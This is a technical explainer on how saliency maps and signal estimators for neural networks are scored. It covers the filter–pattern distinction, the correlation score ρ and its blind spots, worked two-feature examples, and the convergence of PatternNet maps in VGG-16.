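# Measuring how well saliency and signal-estimation methods recover the signal in data

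## Signal, distractor and weights: why a saliency map needs a score

A saliency map gives each feature of an input a score that should show how much that feature matters to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heat map over the picture. For other models, the features may be electrode readings from a scalp or entries in a patient's record. People use these maps to check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as a watermark in a photograph, and sometimes to look for unknown causes of a disease. A signal estimator is a related function that takes an input and estimates the part of it that carries the information the model extracts.

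Many methods produce these maps. A few come up again and again in attempts to score them:

- The gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the output changes when the feature moves slightly.
- Guided BackProp computes the same derivative for a neural network, but sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass crosses a rectifier (ReLU), a unit that outputs zero for any negative input.
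- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards to the pixels.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two.
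- LIME, from Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the original model's outputs near one input and takes the simple model's weights as scores.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value of game theory. A feature's score is its average contribution to the output over all the sets of other features it could join.
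- PatternNet, from Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, runs the gradient's backward pass but puts a direction estimated from data in place of each neuron's weights.

Visual appeal guided much of the early work on these methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it is a poor guide. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. A map that depends on what the network has learned should degrade as this happens. The gradient map changed, but the Guided BackProp map did not, and in the Integrated Gradients map of a junco, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. An edge detector, which has no access to any model, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency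 maps. People expect the evidence for "bird" to lie on the bird, so a map that traces the bird's outline looks right whatever the model computes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the data. On tasks built so that one of several objects determines the label, the gradient and Guided BackProp both passed. The warning about appearances has held up better. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) again found maps that resemble the output of an edge filter.

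### Two features and a distractor

A model with two weights is enough to show that the problem is not confined to pictures. Kindermans and colleagues build their data from a signal y, the quantity the model should extract, and a distractor e, which is structured variation that carries no information about y. The signal enters the first feature only, and the distractor enters both:

x = (1, 0)·y + (1, 1)·e, so that x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e.

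Suppose one microphone picks up a voice, y, and the hum of a room, e, while a second picks up only the hum. Let y and e be independent, each with mean zero and variance one.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. With the weights w = (1, −1), the output is (y + e) − e = y. The best linear prediction from x₁ alone would leave half the variance of y unexplained, because half the variance of x₁ is hum. Prediction from x₂ alone is impossible, because x₂ and y are uncorrelated. Since the two weights are equally large, reading them as a map of where the voice is would place it in both microphones, although the second records only hum.

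Two equations determine the weights. The first, w·(1, 0) = 1, keeps the signal at full strength, and the second, w·(1, 1) = 0, cancels the distractor. If the distractor direction changes, the weights change too, even though the signal direction is still (1, 0). With a distractor of (1, 2), so that x₂ = 2e, the second equation becomes w₁ + 2w₂ = 0 and the weights become (1, −1/2). With a distractor of (1, 1/2), they become (1, −2), so the feature without any signal gets twice the weight, in magnitude, of the feature that contains it.

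If the distractor instead stays at (1, 1) and the signal moves to the second feature, then x₁ = e and x₂ = y + e, and the weights that recover y become (−1, 1). Only the signs of the weights have changed, so a heat map of their absolute values, which is a common way to display them, would look the same before and after. The weights alone therefore cannot show which part of the input produces the output, and that information has to come from the data.

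If the noise is independent from feature to feature and equally strong in each, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the smallest weight vector that lets the signal through points along the signal. How far the weights diverge from the signal therefore depends on how much structure the noise has. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the distractors in deep image networks are largely structured. Their main evidence is a score based on the correlation between a network's outputs and what remains of the input after subtracting the estimated signal.

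### Function, signal and attribution

Part of the confusion comes from expecting one map to show several things. Kindermans and colleagues distinguish three that a map may show. The function is how the model extracts the output from the input; for a linear model it is the weight vector, which they call the filter. The signal is what the model extracts, the part of the input that varies with the output. The attribution is how much each part of the signal contributes to the output; for a linear model it is the entry-by-entry product of the signal and the weights.

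Suppose y = 1 and e = 2, so x = (3, 2). The function's weights are (1, −1). The signal is (1, 0), and the remaining (2, 2) is distractor. Multiplying each weight by the matching signal component gives the attribution, (1 × 1, −1 × 0) = (1, 0). The signal and attribution are equal here only because the weight on x₁ is 1. If the voice were twice as loud, with x₁ = 2y + e, the weights would be (1/2, −1/2) and the signal would be (2, 0), but the attribution would still be (1, 0).

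On this input the methods return the following scores, with a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP, which treats the features as independent:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided BackProp | 1 | −1 |
| LIME (up to a common scale) | 1 | −1 |
| LRP (basic rule), Integrated Gradients, SHAP | 3 | −2 |
| PatternNet | 1 | 0 |

The gradient describes the function accurately but the signal poorly. Guided BackProp is meant to show the signal, but it does no better on a linear model, because without rectifiers it is the same as the gradient. The scores in the third row add up to the correct output, 3 − 2 = 1, but they consist of the true attribution, (1, 0), plus a distractor part, (2, −2), that cancels in the sum and stays visible in the map. Kindermans and colleagues blame such leftover distractor parts for the noisy look of LRP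 heat maps.

These results do not depend on the particular numbers chosen. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed a more general two-feature problem, with correlated Gaussian noise of any strength. Most of the methods they studied gave the uninformative feature a non-zero score. The exceptions all used the statistics of the data as well as the model.

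### From filter to pattern

The direction along which the signal varies, (1, 0) in the example, is the pattern. It can be computed from the filter once the covariance of the inputs is available. In the first version of the example x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so the covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiply it by the weights (1, −1):

first entry: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

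second entry: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result is (1, 0), the pattern. With the distractor at (1, 2), the covariance matrix has rows (2, 2) and (2, 4), the weights are (1, −1/2), and the product is again (1, 0). This works because the product gives the covariance of each feature with the model's output, y. The second feature contributes to y but does not covary with it, so its entry is 0. In general, the pattern is cov[x, y] divided by the variance of y, which is 1 here.

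The idea comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) had already used the same example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (*NeuroImage*, February 2014), with a heartbeat as the distractor in two recording channels. They worried about researchers who train a classifier to tell two mental states apart and then interpret its large weights as the brain regions involved. In their extreme case, a surgeon uses such weights to decide where to cut, removes the wrong tissue and misses the right tissue. They distinguish a backward model, which computes the signal from the measurements, from a forward model, which describes how the signal gives rise to the measurements. Only the forward model's parameters show where the signal is. Their theorem converts a backward model into a forward model. For several outputs, the forward model's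 parameters (the patterns) are the input covariance times the backward model's weights (the filters) times the inverse covariance of the outputs. The forward model is unique if the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signals.

They tested this on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal occupied two corners. A distractor with six times the signal's share of the data overlapped it in one of those corners and also filled a third. They trained three versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on each of 100 data sets and compared the resulting maps with the true signal pattern. The weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty on their size, and at 0.65 and 0.76 with the two usual penalties. The patterns computed from those same weights correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. All three versions had large weights in the corner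 that contained only the distractor.

The gap is large, but the test conditions were favorable because the simulated data were plentiful and obeyed the linear model that the theorem assumes. Haufe and colleagues also ran a less direct check on real data, extracting five rhythms from the scalp recordings of a person resting in a parked car. A single source in the brain should produce a field on the scalp whose shape can be predicted from physics. The best-fitting source matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

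If the model's filter extracts the signal badly, the leftover noise also appears in the pattern. For an ordinary least-squares model, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target, which can be calculated without training a model. In the simulation, that covariance did as well as the patterns. So a pattern is informative about where the signal lies in the data but gives rather little information about how a particular model extracts it. The theorem covers only linear models, but PatternNet extends the idea to deep networks one neuron at a time, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) builds on the same formula.

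### Suppressor variables and the missing answer key

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target by itself but improves prediction by helping to cancel noise in another feature. The feature x₁ alone explains half of the variance of y, and x₁ and x₂ together explain all of it, although x₂ alone explains none.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a reading of 140 is higher relative to normal at age 30 than at 75. A good model will correct the reading for the patient's age, which requires a weight on age. A doctor who sees age marked as important in a saliency map may well conclude, wrongly, that older people are more prone to the disease. Researchers disagree over whether the map is wrong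 in this case, because the model does use age.

We can check a saliency map in the two-feature example because we know the equations put the signal in x₁. We don't have such equations for a mammogram, so we can't check its map the same way. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) considered how to define the correct map for a given model and data set. They found this difficult and settled for the simpler task of sorting features into important and unimportant ones.

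The meaning of a "correct" saliency map is also unsettled. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that are responsible for the label in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction, rightly or wrongly. Real data identify neither. Identifying the first requires knowing how the data arose, which is often what the researcher hoped to learn from the map. One could look for the second by removing a feature and checking whether the output changes, but removing part of a photograph means replacing it with something else, and the altered picture may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

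Expert opinion cannot replace a known correct map, because a model may use a real regularity that no radiologist has noticed, and a radiologist would then reject a correct map. Researchers who want to score saliency methods have therefore either built data in which they know where the signal is or looked for scores that do not require a correct map.

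## A correlation score for signal estimators

Kindermans and colleagues proposed a score that requires no correct map and applies to one neuron at a time. Before its rectifier, a neuron computes a linear function of its input, y = w·x. If the signal estimator S(x) is right, the residual, x − S(x), contains only distractor. The score uses only the output and the residual, which anyone with the weights and a supply of inputs can compute.

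### Why reproducing the output is not enough

An obvious first check is to put the estimated signal back through the weights. Because the weights cancel the distractor, a correct estimate should give the same output as the full input:

w·S(x) = y

This is a single equation, while S(x) has as many unknown entries as the input has features. It is easy to satisfy without any idea of where the signal is. Take any direction u for which w·u is not zero, and let

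S(x) = u · y/(w·u).

Multiplying by w gives (w·u) · y/(w·u) = y, whatever u is.

In the example with two microphones, where x₁ = y + e, x₂ = e and w = (1, −1), the estimators of this kind are S(x) = (1 + t, t)y for any number t, since (1 + t) − t = 1. Setting t = 0 gives the pattern, (1, 0). The estimator with t = −1 also passes the check, but its direction is (0, −1), which puts the whole voice, with its sign reversed, in the microphone that records only hum.

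Existing saliency methods correspond to particular choices of S. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) worked out what several of these methods assume about the data. The basic rule of LRP treats the entire input as signal, so S(x) = x. Methods that follow the gradient assume that the signal varies along the weights, so u = w and S(x) = w · y/(w·w). In the example, this weight-based estimator is (1/2, −1/2)y, the case t = −1/2. Both estimators reproduce the output exactly.

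The 2016 paper still compared the resulting maps by eye, using handwritten digits with added noise. Some maps, including one based on patterns, marked the black area around a digit more strongly than the digit itself. This could be a fault, or it could be correct, since filling the gap at the top of a 4 turns it into a 9. The paper ended by calling for benchmark tasks in which the relevant component is known. The score that followed a year later used a different approach.

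### Searching the residual for the output

If S(x) captures all of the signal, the residual should be useless for predicting y. Kindermans and colleagues therefore try to predict y from the residual with a linear function, and subtract the best correlation they can get from 1:

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

Here v can be any vector with one weight per feature, and the correlation is computed over many inputs. Reversing the sign of v reverses the sign of the correlation, so the maximum is never negative and ρ lies between 0 and 1. An estimator that returns zero for every input gets the lowest score, because the residual is then the whole input and v = w recovers y perfectly.

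The search over v is necessary because the neuron's own weights w cannot detect signal left in the residual. Whenever w·S(x) = y, multiplying the residual by w gives y − y = 0, so the contributions of any leftover signal and the distractor cancel.

Finding the best v is a least-squares regression of y on the residual. Multiplying v by a positive constant does not change the correlation, so we can choose the constant that gives v·r the same variance as y, where r is the residual. If y and r both have mean zero, the mean squared error of the prediction is then

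E[(y − v·r)²] = 2 var(y) · (1 − corr(y, v·r)),

and the v with the smallest error is the v with the highest correlation. In practice one runs the regression and correlates its fitted values with y. Statisticians know the result as the multiple correlation coefficient, R. Its square is the share of the variance of y that the residual explains. Because ρ subtracts R and not R², small leaks are expensive: a residual that explains 1% of the variance of y lowers the score by 0.1.

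### Scores in the two-feature example

The estimator (1 + t, t)y leaves the following residual:

first entry: y + e − (1 + t)y = e − ty

second entry: e − ty

The entries are identical, so v can do no more than rescale e − ty. With y and e independent and of variance one, the covariance of y with e − ty is −t, and the variance of e − ty is 1 + t². The score is therefore

ρ = 1 − |t|/√(1 + t²).

The pattern scores 1. The weight-based estimator leaves a residual of e + y/2 in both entries, which explains a fifth of the variance of y, so it scores 0.55. The directions (2, 1) and (0, −1) both score 0.29. In these cases the score falls as t moves away from zero in either direction, as one would hope.

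The score works less well when the loudness of the hum changes. If e has standard deviation σ, the score becomes 1 − |t|/√(σ² + t²). The table gives the score for a hum a tenth as strong as the voice, equally strong, and ten times as strong. The second column gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between S(x) and the true signal. The true signal has a mean square of 1.

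| Estimator | Mean squared error | ρ, σ = 0.1 | ρ, σ = 1 | ρ, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0)y, the pattern | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, −1/2)y, weight-based | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| (2, 1)y | 2 | 0.005 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| (0, −1)y | 2 | 0.005 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

The estimate's error is ty in each entry and does not depend on e, so each estimator is equally wrong in all three columns. The scores differ because the hum affects how easily a regression can find the leaked voice. With a loud hum, an estimator that puts the entire voice in the wrong microphone scores 0.90.

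So ρ measures how much signal leaks into the residual, relative to the distractor there, rather than how far the estimate is from the true signal. A neuron with a score of 0.95 does not necessarily have a better estimate than one with a score of 0.55. Comparing two estimators on the same neuron is safer because the distractor is the same for both. Even then, with more than two features, an estimator whose errors fall where the distractor is strong will score higher than an equally wrong one whose errors fall where it is weak.

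### Estimators with a perfect score

An estimator scores 1 when no v produces any correlation, which means that every entry of the residual has zero covariance with y. The covariance of a difference is the difference of the covariances, so the condition cov[x − S(x), y] = 0 becomes

cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y].

This is one equation per feature, where the first check had only one in total. Kindermans and colleagues derive two estimators from it.

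For the linear estimator, assume that the signal is proportional to the output, S(x) = ay, with a fixed vector a. The right-hand side is then a · var(y), and so

a = cov[x, y]/var(y),

which is the pattern. It also passes the first check, because w·a = cov[w·x, y]/var(y) = 1. Haufe and colleagues, whose theorem gives the same vector, noted a second route to it: choose the a for which ay fits the inputs best in the least-squares sense. Their proof that the answer is unique relies on the form ay. Without that restriction, many other estimators meet the covariance condition, as Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge.

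*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence for the formula in a setting where the true direction is known. The paper applies the formula to the hidden layers of image classifiers to find the direction in which the activations move when a concept, such as a printed timestamp, is present. A yes-or-no label for the concept replaces y, so the pattern points along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. The three data sets were photographs of skin lesions with inserted timestamps, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. The researchers found the true direction by comparing each image's activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the pattern was closer to this direction than the weights of a linear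 classifier were, although the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The linear theory predicts this difference between filter and pattern, and these results show it in a non-linear network.

### Two patterns for a rectified neuron

Most neurons in these networks end in a rectifier, which turns every negative y into zero. Training therefore does not push the weights to cancel the distractor precisely when y is negative, so signal and distractor may differ between inputs that activate the neuron and those that do not. To allow for this, Kindermans and colleagues use a two-component estimator with a separate pattern for each case, where S(x) = a₊y when y is positive and S(x) = a₋y otherwise.

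To find a₊ and a₋, let π be the share of inputs with positive y, and let E₊ and E₋ be averages over the inputs with positive y and over the rest. The covariance splits into two terms:

cov[x, y] = π(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) + (1 − π)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x]E[y])

The covariance of S(x) with y splits in the same way. The condition for a perfect score only requires the two sums to be equal, but Kindermans and colleagues make the terms equal one by one. On inputs with positive y, substituting a₊y for the signal gives a₊(E₊[y²] − E₊[y]E[y]), and therefore

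a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (E₊[y²] − E₊[y]E[y]).

The formula for a₋ has E₋ in place of E₊. In both formulas, E[y] is the average over all inputs. Multiplying the numerator by w gives the denominator, so w·a₊ = 1 and the estimator reproduces the output. If the signal varies along one direction throughout, as in the original example, a₊ and a₋ both equal the ordinary pattern.

To see what the split achieves, suppose a second speaker talks into the second microphone whenever the first speaker is silent. When the first speaker talks, x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, with y positive. When the second speaker talks, x₁ = e and x₂ = |y| + e, with y negative. The weights (1, −1) still give y, and a rectifier makes the neuron fire for the first speaker only. Let y be standard normal. The covariances of x₁ and x₂ with y are 1/2 and −1/2, so the linear estimator uses the direction (1/2, −1/2) and attributes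 each voice to both microphones. The two-component formulas give a₊ = (1, 0) and a₋ = (0, −1), which attribute each voice only to the microphone its speaker uses.

But on the full set of inputs, both estimators score 1. The linear estimator leaves e + |y|/2 in both entries of the residual, and |y| is uncorrelated with y. With or without a rectifier, the linear estimator meets the covariance condition on any data set used to compute its covariances. The two estimators' values of ρ can differ only if one computes the score on other data, on the rectified output, or on a subset of the inputs. On the inputs that make this neuron fire, |y| equals y, so the linear estimator scores 0.71, while the two-component estimator still scores 1.

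PatternLocal, the method of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, takes the idea of separate patterns further by computing a new pattern around every input. It starts from a local linear approximation to the model, such as one from LIME, and gives more weight to training examples near the input. The pattern is the weighted covariance of the features with the approximation's output, divided by the weighted variance of that output plus a small constant for stability. If the true label replaced the approximation's output, the pattern would describe the task rather than the model.

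The paper's small example has x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The gradient's weight on the noise feature x₃ is proportional to s₁ − s₂, so it is almost never zero. The three terms in the pattern's entry for x₃ cancel, and the cancellation is exact if the neighborhood is wide enough that its covariances equal those of the whole data set.

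ρ scores each neuron separately, so a high ρ for every neuron does not guarantee a good map for the network. PatternNet multiplies the patterns of successive layers, and *When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that this product is prone to converge to a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map, so for a given picture the maps for "cat" and "dog" would differ only in scale.

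### Distractor left in the estimate

Since ρ examines only the residual, an estimator can also get a high score by leaving distractor in the estimated signal. Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, raised this objection while adapting PatternAttribution, a sister method of PatternNet, to a classifier of Amazon reviews. They consider an artificial estimator that returns the true signal plus m times the distractor:

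S_m(x) = s + m·d

The residual of S_m is x − S_m(x) = (1 − m)d, which contains only distractor, so ρ is 1 however large m is. S_m also reproduces the output, because the weights cancel d. For the earlier input (3, 2), with signal (1, 0) and distractor (2, 2), m = 3 gives the estimate (7, 6) and the residual (−4, −4). Averaged over all inputs, where y and e again have variance one, the mean squared error of this estimator is 18. The weight-based estimator has an error of 0.5 but a lower score, 0.55.

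Building S₃ requires knowing the true signal, so nobody would do it by accident. But m = 1 gives the identity, S(x) = x, which requires no knowledge at all and is the assumption behind basic LRP. The identity trivially satisfies cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y]. Its residual is zero for every input, so the correlation is undefined, but with m = 0.99, or any other value close to 1, the score is exactly 1. Kindermans and colleagues criticize LRP for leaving distractor in its maps, but their score does not detect that fault.

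Harbecke and colleagues proposed a corrected score:

ρ′(S) = max over v₁ of corr(w·x, v₁·S(x)) − max over v₂ of corr(w·x, v₂·(x − S(x)))

The second term is the same as in ρ. The first is meant to measure how much noise remains in the estimated signal, on the reasoning that noise should weaken the correlation between S(x) and the output. They left the evaluation of existing estimators with ρ′ to others.

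A short calculation, which their paper does not contain, shows that the correction has no effect on the estimators it was meant to catch. Suppose that w·S(x) = y, and choose v₁ = w. Then v₁·S(x) is equal to y, and its correlation with w·x, which is also y, is 1. No correlation can be higher, so the first term is 1 and

ρ′(S) = 1 − max over v₂ of corr(w·x, v₂·(x − S(x))) = ρ(S).

All the estimators discussed above, except the one that always returns zero, reproduce the output, so ρ′ and ρ agree on them. For the estimate (7, 6), the weights (1, −1) give the correct output, 7 − 6 = 1, and S₃ still has a perfect score.

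The correction fails for the same reason that weights make poor saliency maps. Because v₁ can be chosen freely, a linear function of S(x) can cancel the distractor in the estimate, just as w cancels it in the input, so the distractor does not lower the first term. That term falls below 1 only if S(x) has lost information about y, as happens when an estimator returns random values. The simpler check w·S(x) = y already detects that failure.

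### Penalizing variation that the output does not explain

What both scores lack is a penalty on variation in S(x) that y does not explain. One candidate is the size of the estimate. Let all variables have mean zero, and write S(x) = by + q, where q is the part of the estimate uncorrelated with y. The condition for a perfect score forces b to equal the pattern a but leaves q completely free. The mean squared size of the estimate is

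E|S(x)|² = |a|² var(y) + E|q|²,

which is smallest when q is zero. Of all the estimators that meet the condition, the linear one is therefore the smallest. In the original two-feature example its mean squared size is 1, compared with 3 for the identity and 19 for S₃.

*LEACE* (2023) contains an equivalent result for a different problem, editing a model's internal activations so that no linear classifier can detect a given concept in them. The edited activations must have zero covariance with the concept, and *LEACE* finds the edit that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change. If the concept is replaced with y = w·x, this edit subtracts the linear estimator, cov[x, y]/var(y) · y, from the input. The original proof about classifiers applies to class labels, whereas y is continuous. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) uses the continuous version, in which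 zero covariance rules out any linear prediction under squared error.

That paper also works through a case in which the quantity to be removed has as many dimensions as the input. The only linear edit that meets the condition then deletes everything, even though the covariances are small. Similarly, if a residual had to be uncorrelated with every neuron of a wide layer at once, and the layer had as many independent neurons as inputs, the identity would be the only linear estimator left. The condition is therefore useful only for a few outputs at a time.

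A penalty on size is also biased. In the example with two speakers, the linear estimator has a mean squared size of 0.5 and the correct two-component estimator has 1, so the penalty would favor the wrong one. The extra part, |y|/2 in each entry, is uncorrelated with y but completely determined by it. A better penalty would be the spread of S(x) among inputs that share the same y. This is zero for both the linear and the two-component estimator, and in the original example it is 2 for the identity and 18 for S₃. It would penalize estimators that keep the distractor, but it would not distinguish the two estimators in the two-speaker example. Distinguishing them would require testing the residual for any statistical dependence on y. Regressing y on the residual would not work, however flexible the regression, because a given value of e + |y|/2 is equally likely to come from either speaker.

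## The correlation score applied to an image network

Kindermans and colleagues used ρ to compare four estimators on the neurons of VGG-16: random directions, the weight-based estimator, the linear estimator and the two-component estimator. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, whose neurons each take input from a small patch of the layer below, followed by three dense layers, whose neurons each take input from the whole layer below. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

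Kindermans and colleagues fitted the linear and two-component patterns on the first half of the training set, searched for the best v on the second half, and computed the scores on the 50,000 validation images. This kept an estimator from scoring well by overfitting the images it was fitted on. The patterns have explicit formulas and took three to four hours to compute on four graphics processors. Every weight vector in the network needs its own regression for v, and solving them all exactly would have been too slow. They used gradient descent to approximate the solutions instead, which took about 24 hours per estimator. If gradient descent stops short of the best v, it misses some of the leaked signal and ρ comes out too high.

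### Scores by layer

Random directions removed almost none of the correlation between the residual and the output. The weight-based estimator removed some of it in the first layer, but did little better than random directions in the higher layers. This counts against Guided BackProp, which implicitly assumes that the signal varies along the weights. The linear and two-component estimators removed much more throughout the network. They scored about the same in all but one of the convolutional layers. In the dense layers, the two-component estimator was best, while the linear one left considerable correlation.

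Kindermans and colleagues conclude from the first-layer result that weights and patterns are similar there. This conclusion compares layers, and ρ is a poor guide for that because the distractor also changes between layers. Evidence from other networks supports the broader finding that weights and patterns differ. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports median cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 between weights and patterns in linear classifiers trained on the internal states of two language models.

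The gap between the linear and two-component estimators in the dense layers is harder to explain. Both satisfy the covariance condition, so both should score 1 apart from sampling error. Sampling error cannot explain the two-component estimator's advantage, because it affects that estimator at least as much. With p inputs and n images, chance errors in a fitted pattern let the best v reach a correlation of roughly √(p/n). For about 640,000 images, this is 0.2 in the first dense layer, which has 25,088 inputs, and 0.08 in the other two, which have 4,096 each.

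Kindermans and colleagues argue that the linear estimator leaves information in the residual about whether the neuron fired. That may be true, but over the full range of inputs it would affect ρ only if the target were the rectified output, and the paper defines ρ with the output before the rectifier. In the example with two speakers, using the rectified output would give the linear estimator 0.85 and the two-component estimator 1. A systematic difference between the two halves of the training set could also have produced a gap in the scores.

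The comparison leaves out the identity estimator, S(x) = x, though the paper includes it in its second experiment. One likely reason is that its ρ is undefined. Changing the estimator slightly doesn't resolve this, because the score depends on the change. Shrinking only the distractor by 1% gives a score of 1, as before, but shrinking the whole input by 1% leaves a residual of 0.01x, from which v = w recovers the output perfectly, so the score is 0. The published scores therefore give no evidence that the fitted patterns improve on the assumption behind basic LRP, and that evidence has to come from the second experiment.

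### A different ranking when patches are removed

In the second experiment, Kindermans and colleagues evaluated whole attribution maps. They computed a map for each estimator by multiplying the estimated signal by the weights, layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels. They divided the image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, summed the map's values within each patch, and ranked the patches from highest to lowest. Then they replaced one patch at a time, in that order, with its average color, and recorded the network's confidence in its original class after each of 100 steps. The 100 replacements covered about a sixth of the image. A faster drop in confidence indicates a better map, on the assumption that it means the removed patches mattered to the network.

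| Estimator | ρ in convolutional layers | ρ in dense layers | Place in the patch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-component | high | highest | 1 |
| Identity | not scored | not scored | 2 |
| Weight-based | near random above the first layer | near random | 3 |
| Linear | high | intermediate | 4 |
| Random | near zero | near zero | 5 |

In the patch test, where "random" means a random order of patches, the two-component estimator did best by a large margin. The linear estimator had nearly matched it on ρ in the convolutional layers, but in this test it did worse than the weight-based estimator, which had barely beaten random directions. It also did worse than the identity, which does not separate signal from distractor.

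This may be partly because the two tests use different inputs. ρ covers all the inputs to a neuron, whereas an attribution map passes only through neurons that fired on that image. In the example with two speakers, the linear estimator scores 1 over all inputs, yet its direction, (1/2, −1/2), is the same as the weight-based estimator's. So an estimator can score perfectly on ρ and still have no advantage on the inputs that matter for the map.

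This would explain why the linear estimator loses its lead, but not why it falls behind. The patch test is also imperfect, because it relies on altered pictures. Still, from the ρ scores for the convolutional layers alone, we would have expected the linear estimator to produce one of the best maps.

### Good neurons, bad map

Another reason for the disagreement is that good estimates for single neurons may not combine into a good estimate for the network. This problem occurs even in a linear network, which has no rectifiers.

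Take the two microphones again, with x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, and insert a hidden layer of two neurons that simply copy x₁ and x₂. The output is still x₁ − x₂ = y. Computed separately, the patterns are:

copy of x₁: cov[x, x₁]/var(x₁) = (2, 1)/2 = (1, 1/2)

copy of x₂: cov[x, x₂]/var(x₂) = (1, 1)/1 = (1, 1)

output: (1, 0)

Each of the three neurons has a ρ of 1. PatternNet starts from the output's pattern and replaces each hidden neuron with that neuron's own pattern, which gives

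1 × (1, 1/2) + 0 × (1, 1) = (1, 1/2).

The correct answer is still (1, 0), but the map now places part of the voice in the microphone that records only hum. This happens because the copy of x₁ contains both voice and hum, so its pattern includes everything that varies with either. The theorem of Haufe and colleagues for several outputs avoids this error by multiplying by the inverse covariance of the outputs, which corrects for correlations between the neurons. Working one neuron at a time uses only each neuron's variance, so it is correct only if the neurons are uncorrelated.

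Adding copying layers makes the result worse. Suppose a second output gives the hum, e, whose correct pattern is (1, 1). The table shows PatternNet's maps for both outputs, scaled so the first entry is 1.

| Copying layers | Map for the voice | Map for the hum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 0.50) | (1, 0.75) |
| 2 | (1, 0.67) | (1, 0.71) |
| 3 | (1, 0.70) | (1, 0.71) |

After three layers that leave their input unchanged, the two maps are almost the same. Each backward step multiplies the part of the map along (1, 0.71) by 1.71 and the remaining part by 0.29, so the remaining part soon becomes negligible. The product of the pattern matrices is then close to rank one, even though every neuron in the network still has a perfect score.

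### Maps that hardly depend on the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* found this kind of convergence in real image networks. The cause is easiest to see in methods that pass only positive contributions backwards, including one common variant of LRP. In these methods, each layer multiplies the map by a non-negative matrix. The columns of such a matrix span a cone, and multiplying by another such matrix only mixes the columns, so the result stays inside the cone. The cone narrows with each layer until it is practically a single direction. The paper proves this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. In simulations, the convergence was exponentially fast.

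The proof does not cover PatternNet, whose patterns can have negative entries, so the paper makes a different argument for it. Computing a pattern involves multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Repeating that multiplication, a standard method called power iteration, finds the direction in which the data vary most, and a single step already tilts every pattern towards that direction. In almost all layers of VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest, so the matrix stretches one direction far more than any other. This convergence is a problem when an image contains two signals, such as one for a cat and one for a dog, though the paper points out that it might be desirable if the common direction were the signal.

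PatternAttribution, which produced the best map in the patch test, multiplies the weights by the patterns entry by entry. The researchers could not prove that this product converges. In the only set of fitted patterns they had to examine, the product's largest singular value was larger relative to the rest than it was for the weights alone, and the dominant directions of successive layers lined up in some places.

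They then tested a range of methods on 200 images, using VGG-16, the deeper network ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network:

- They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical pictures, the converging methods came very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.
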